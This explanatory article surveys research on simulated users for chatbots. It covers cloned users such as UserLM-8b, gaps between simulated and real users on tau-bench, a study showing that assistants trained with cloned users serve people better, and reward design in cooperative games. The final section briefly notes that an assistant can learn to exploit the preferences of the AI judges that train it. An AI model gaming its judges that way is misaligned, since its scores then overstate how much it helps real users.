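A person who asks a chatbot for help also has a goal that the chatbot can't observe directly. They may reveal it gradually, leave out details or change their mind. Developers often train and test chatbots with a simulated user, usually another language model prompted to act as a person. Language models trained to be helpful tend to be too cooperative in this role.

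In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead cloned real users by training a model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT to predict what the person would write next. They also gave the model a one-sentence summary of what the person wanted, so that a designer can direct the simulated user to a particular task. The model also learned when people leave a conversation. Its F1 score for predicting the end of real conversations, which penalizes both missed endings and false alarms, was 64 out of 100, compared with 1 to 15 for prompted assistants. A detector of AI-generated text gave UserLM-8b's messages an average score of 80 for human authorship, compared with 90 for real users and 0 to 3 for prompted assistants.

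GPT-4o scored 57.4% on mathematics and programming tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. That is plausible, but UserLM-8b also provided less of the necessary information and often added extra demands. Without results from real people on the same tasks, it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects human behaviour.

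Two studies have made such a comparison on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an assistant can look up and change orders or flight bookings. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulated user could move the assistant's success rate from 67% to 76%. They then had people attempt 18 of the tasks with the assistant. With participants in the United States, it succeeded in 31% of attempts at tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in 39% of attempts at tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Part of both differences is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. But regression to the mean can't explain why the simulation's average error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African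 American Vernacular English.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the larger study, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. It combines measures of behaviour, task success and feedback into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below GPT-4o with ordinary prompting, which scored 71.2. UserLM-8b was especially unlike people in how it shared information. Its training conversations came from a general chatbot, where users seldom have to supply order numbers or follow a company's rules. A model trained to imitate people in one setting can therefore be a poor model of people in another.

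### Training assistants with cloned users

These gaps matter for training only if they make the resulting assistant worse for real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One was a 14-billion-parameter language model playing a user, and another was a clone made by training the same model on real conversations. The simulated user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see. After at most five exchanges, two other language models that could see the goal scored the assistant's help, and the assistant was trained by reinforcement learning to raise that score. The set-up has the structure of an assistance game, with language models supplying the reward.

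The table gives average scores out of 100 with three simulated users. The third simulated user was a clone of users from a different period, which none of the assistants had encountered. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which real people preferred the trained assistant to the original one.

| Assistant trained with | Role-playing user | Cloned user | Second cloned user | Preferred by people |
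|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated user | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Cloned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with that user but had no measurable gain with people. The assistant trained with the clone did better with every simulated user, and people preferred it to the other in 57.3% of comparisons. Both of its advantages in the human study are statistically significant.

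A better clone also produced a better assistant. On a separate set of tasks from real conversations, the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter clone beat the original in 68% of comparisons, and the one trained with a 32-billion-parameter clone beat it in 75%. Larger role-playing models brought no significant improvement. Giving the role-playing user a real opening message and a personality helped, but not enough to match the clone. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to act as the human in an assistance game, possibly with fine-tuning on real chats. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, simulated users fine-tuned on real chats produced better assistants than those that were only prompted.

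In the human study, 283 people asked for help with a blog post, a story or a personal statement. They saw replies from two assistants side by side, and the conversation continued from the reply they preferred. The results therefore measure preferences between individual replies, and a whole conversation with either assistant might have gone differently. The assistants had 3 billion parameters and all the tasks involved writing, so the size of the gain could differ for larger assistants or other kinds of work.

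The experiment supports using cloned users rather than role-playing ones as practice partners. It doesn't show whether practice works better than imitation, because the original assistant had already received general instruction training rather than training only on demonstrations of good help. The Minecraft study is closer to that comparison but uses far less human data.

### Where the reward is hard to write down

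The Minecraft assistant could practise because the researchers could count how many blocks the current structure was from the finished house. In Moving Out, a reward for delivering objects was too rare for self-play agents to learn from, so Kang and colleagues had to design rewards for moving towards an object, picking it up and helping a partner who was struggling with a large one. On one map they rewarded the agents for approaching the short sides of a rectangular object, because it fits through the passage more easily when held that way. Rewards this detailed specify much of the strategy, and small changes to them could produce quite different behaviour.

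The clones learned such strategies from recordings. On a map where one player usually led and the other followed, they quickly went to the same object, whereas the self-play agents often wandered until one of them grasped something. Copying caused trouble on another map, where some people fetched small objects first and others started with a medium-sized one, so two clones sometimes began different plans at the same time.

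Conversation has no measure of success equivalent to counting blocks. Suh and colleagues used language models as judges, with different judges for the final evaluation because an assistant can learn to exploit the preferences of the judges that train it. Where no judge is reliable enough, examples of good help may be the only usable signal. Even with a reward, these methods depend on imitation before practice starts. AssistanceZero's simulated builder began as a clone, BASS chooses among a clone's suggestions, and the most useful simulated user in Suh and colleagues' study was a clone of real users.
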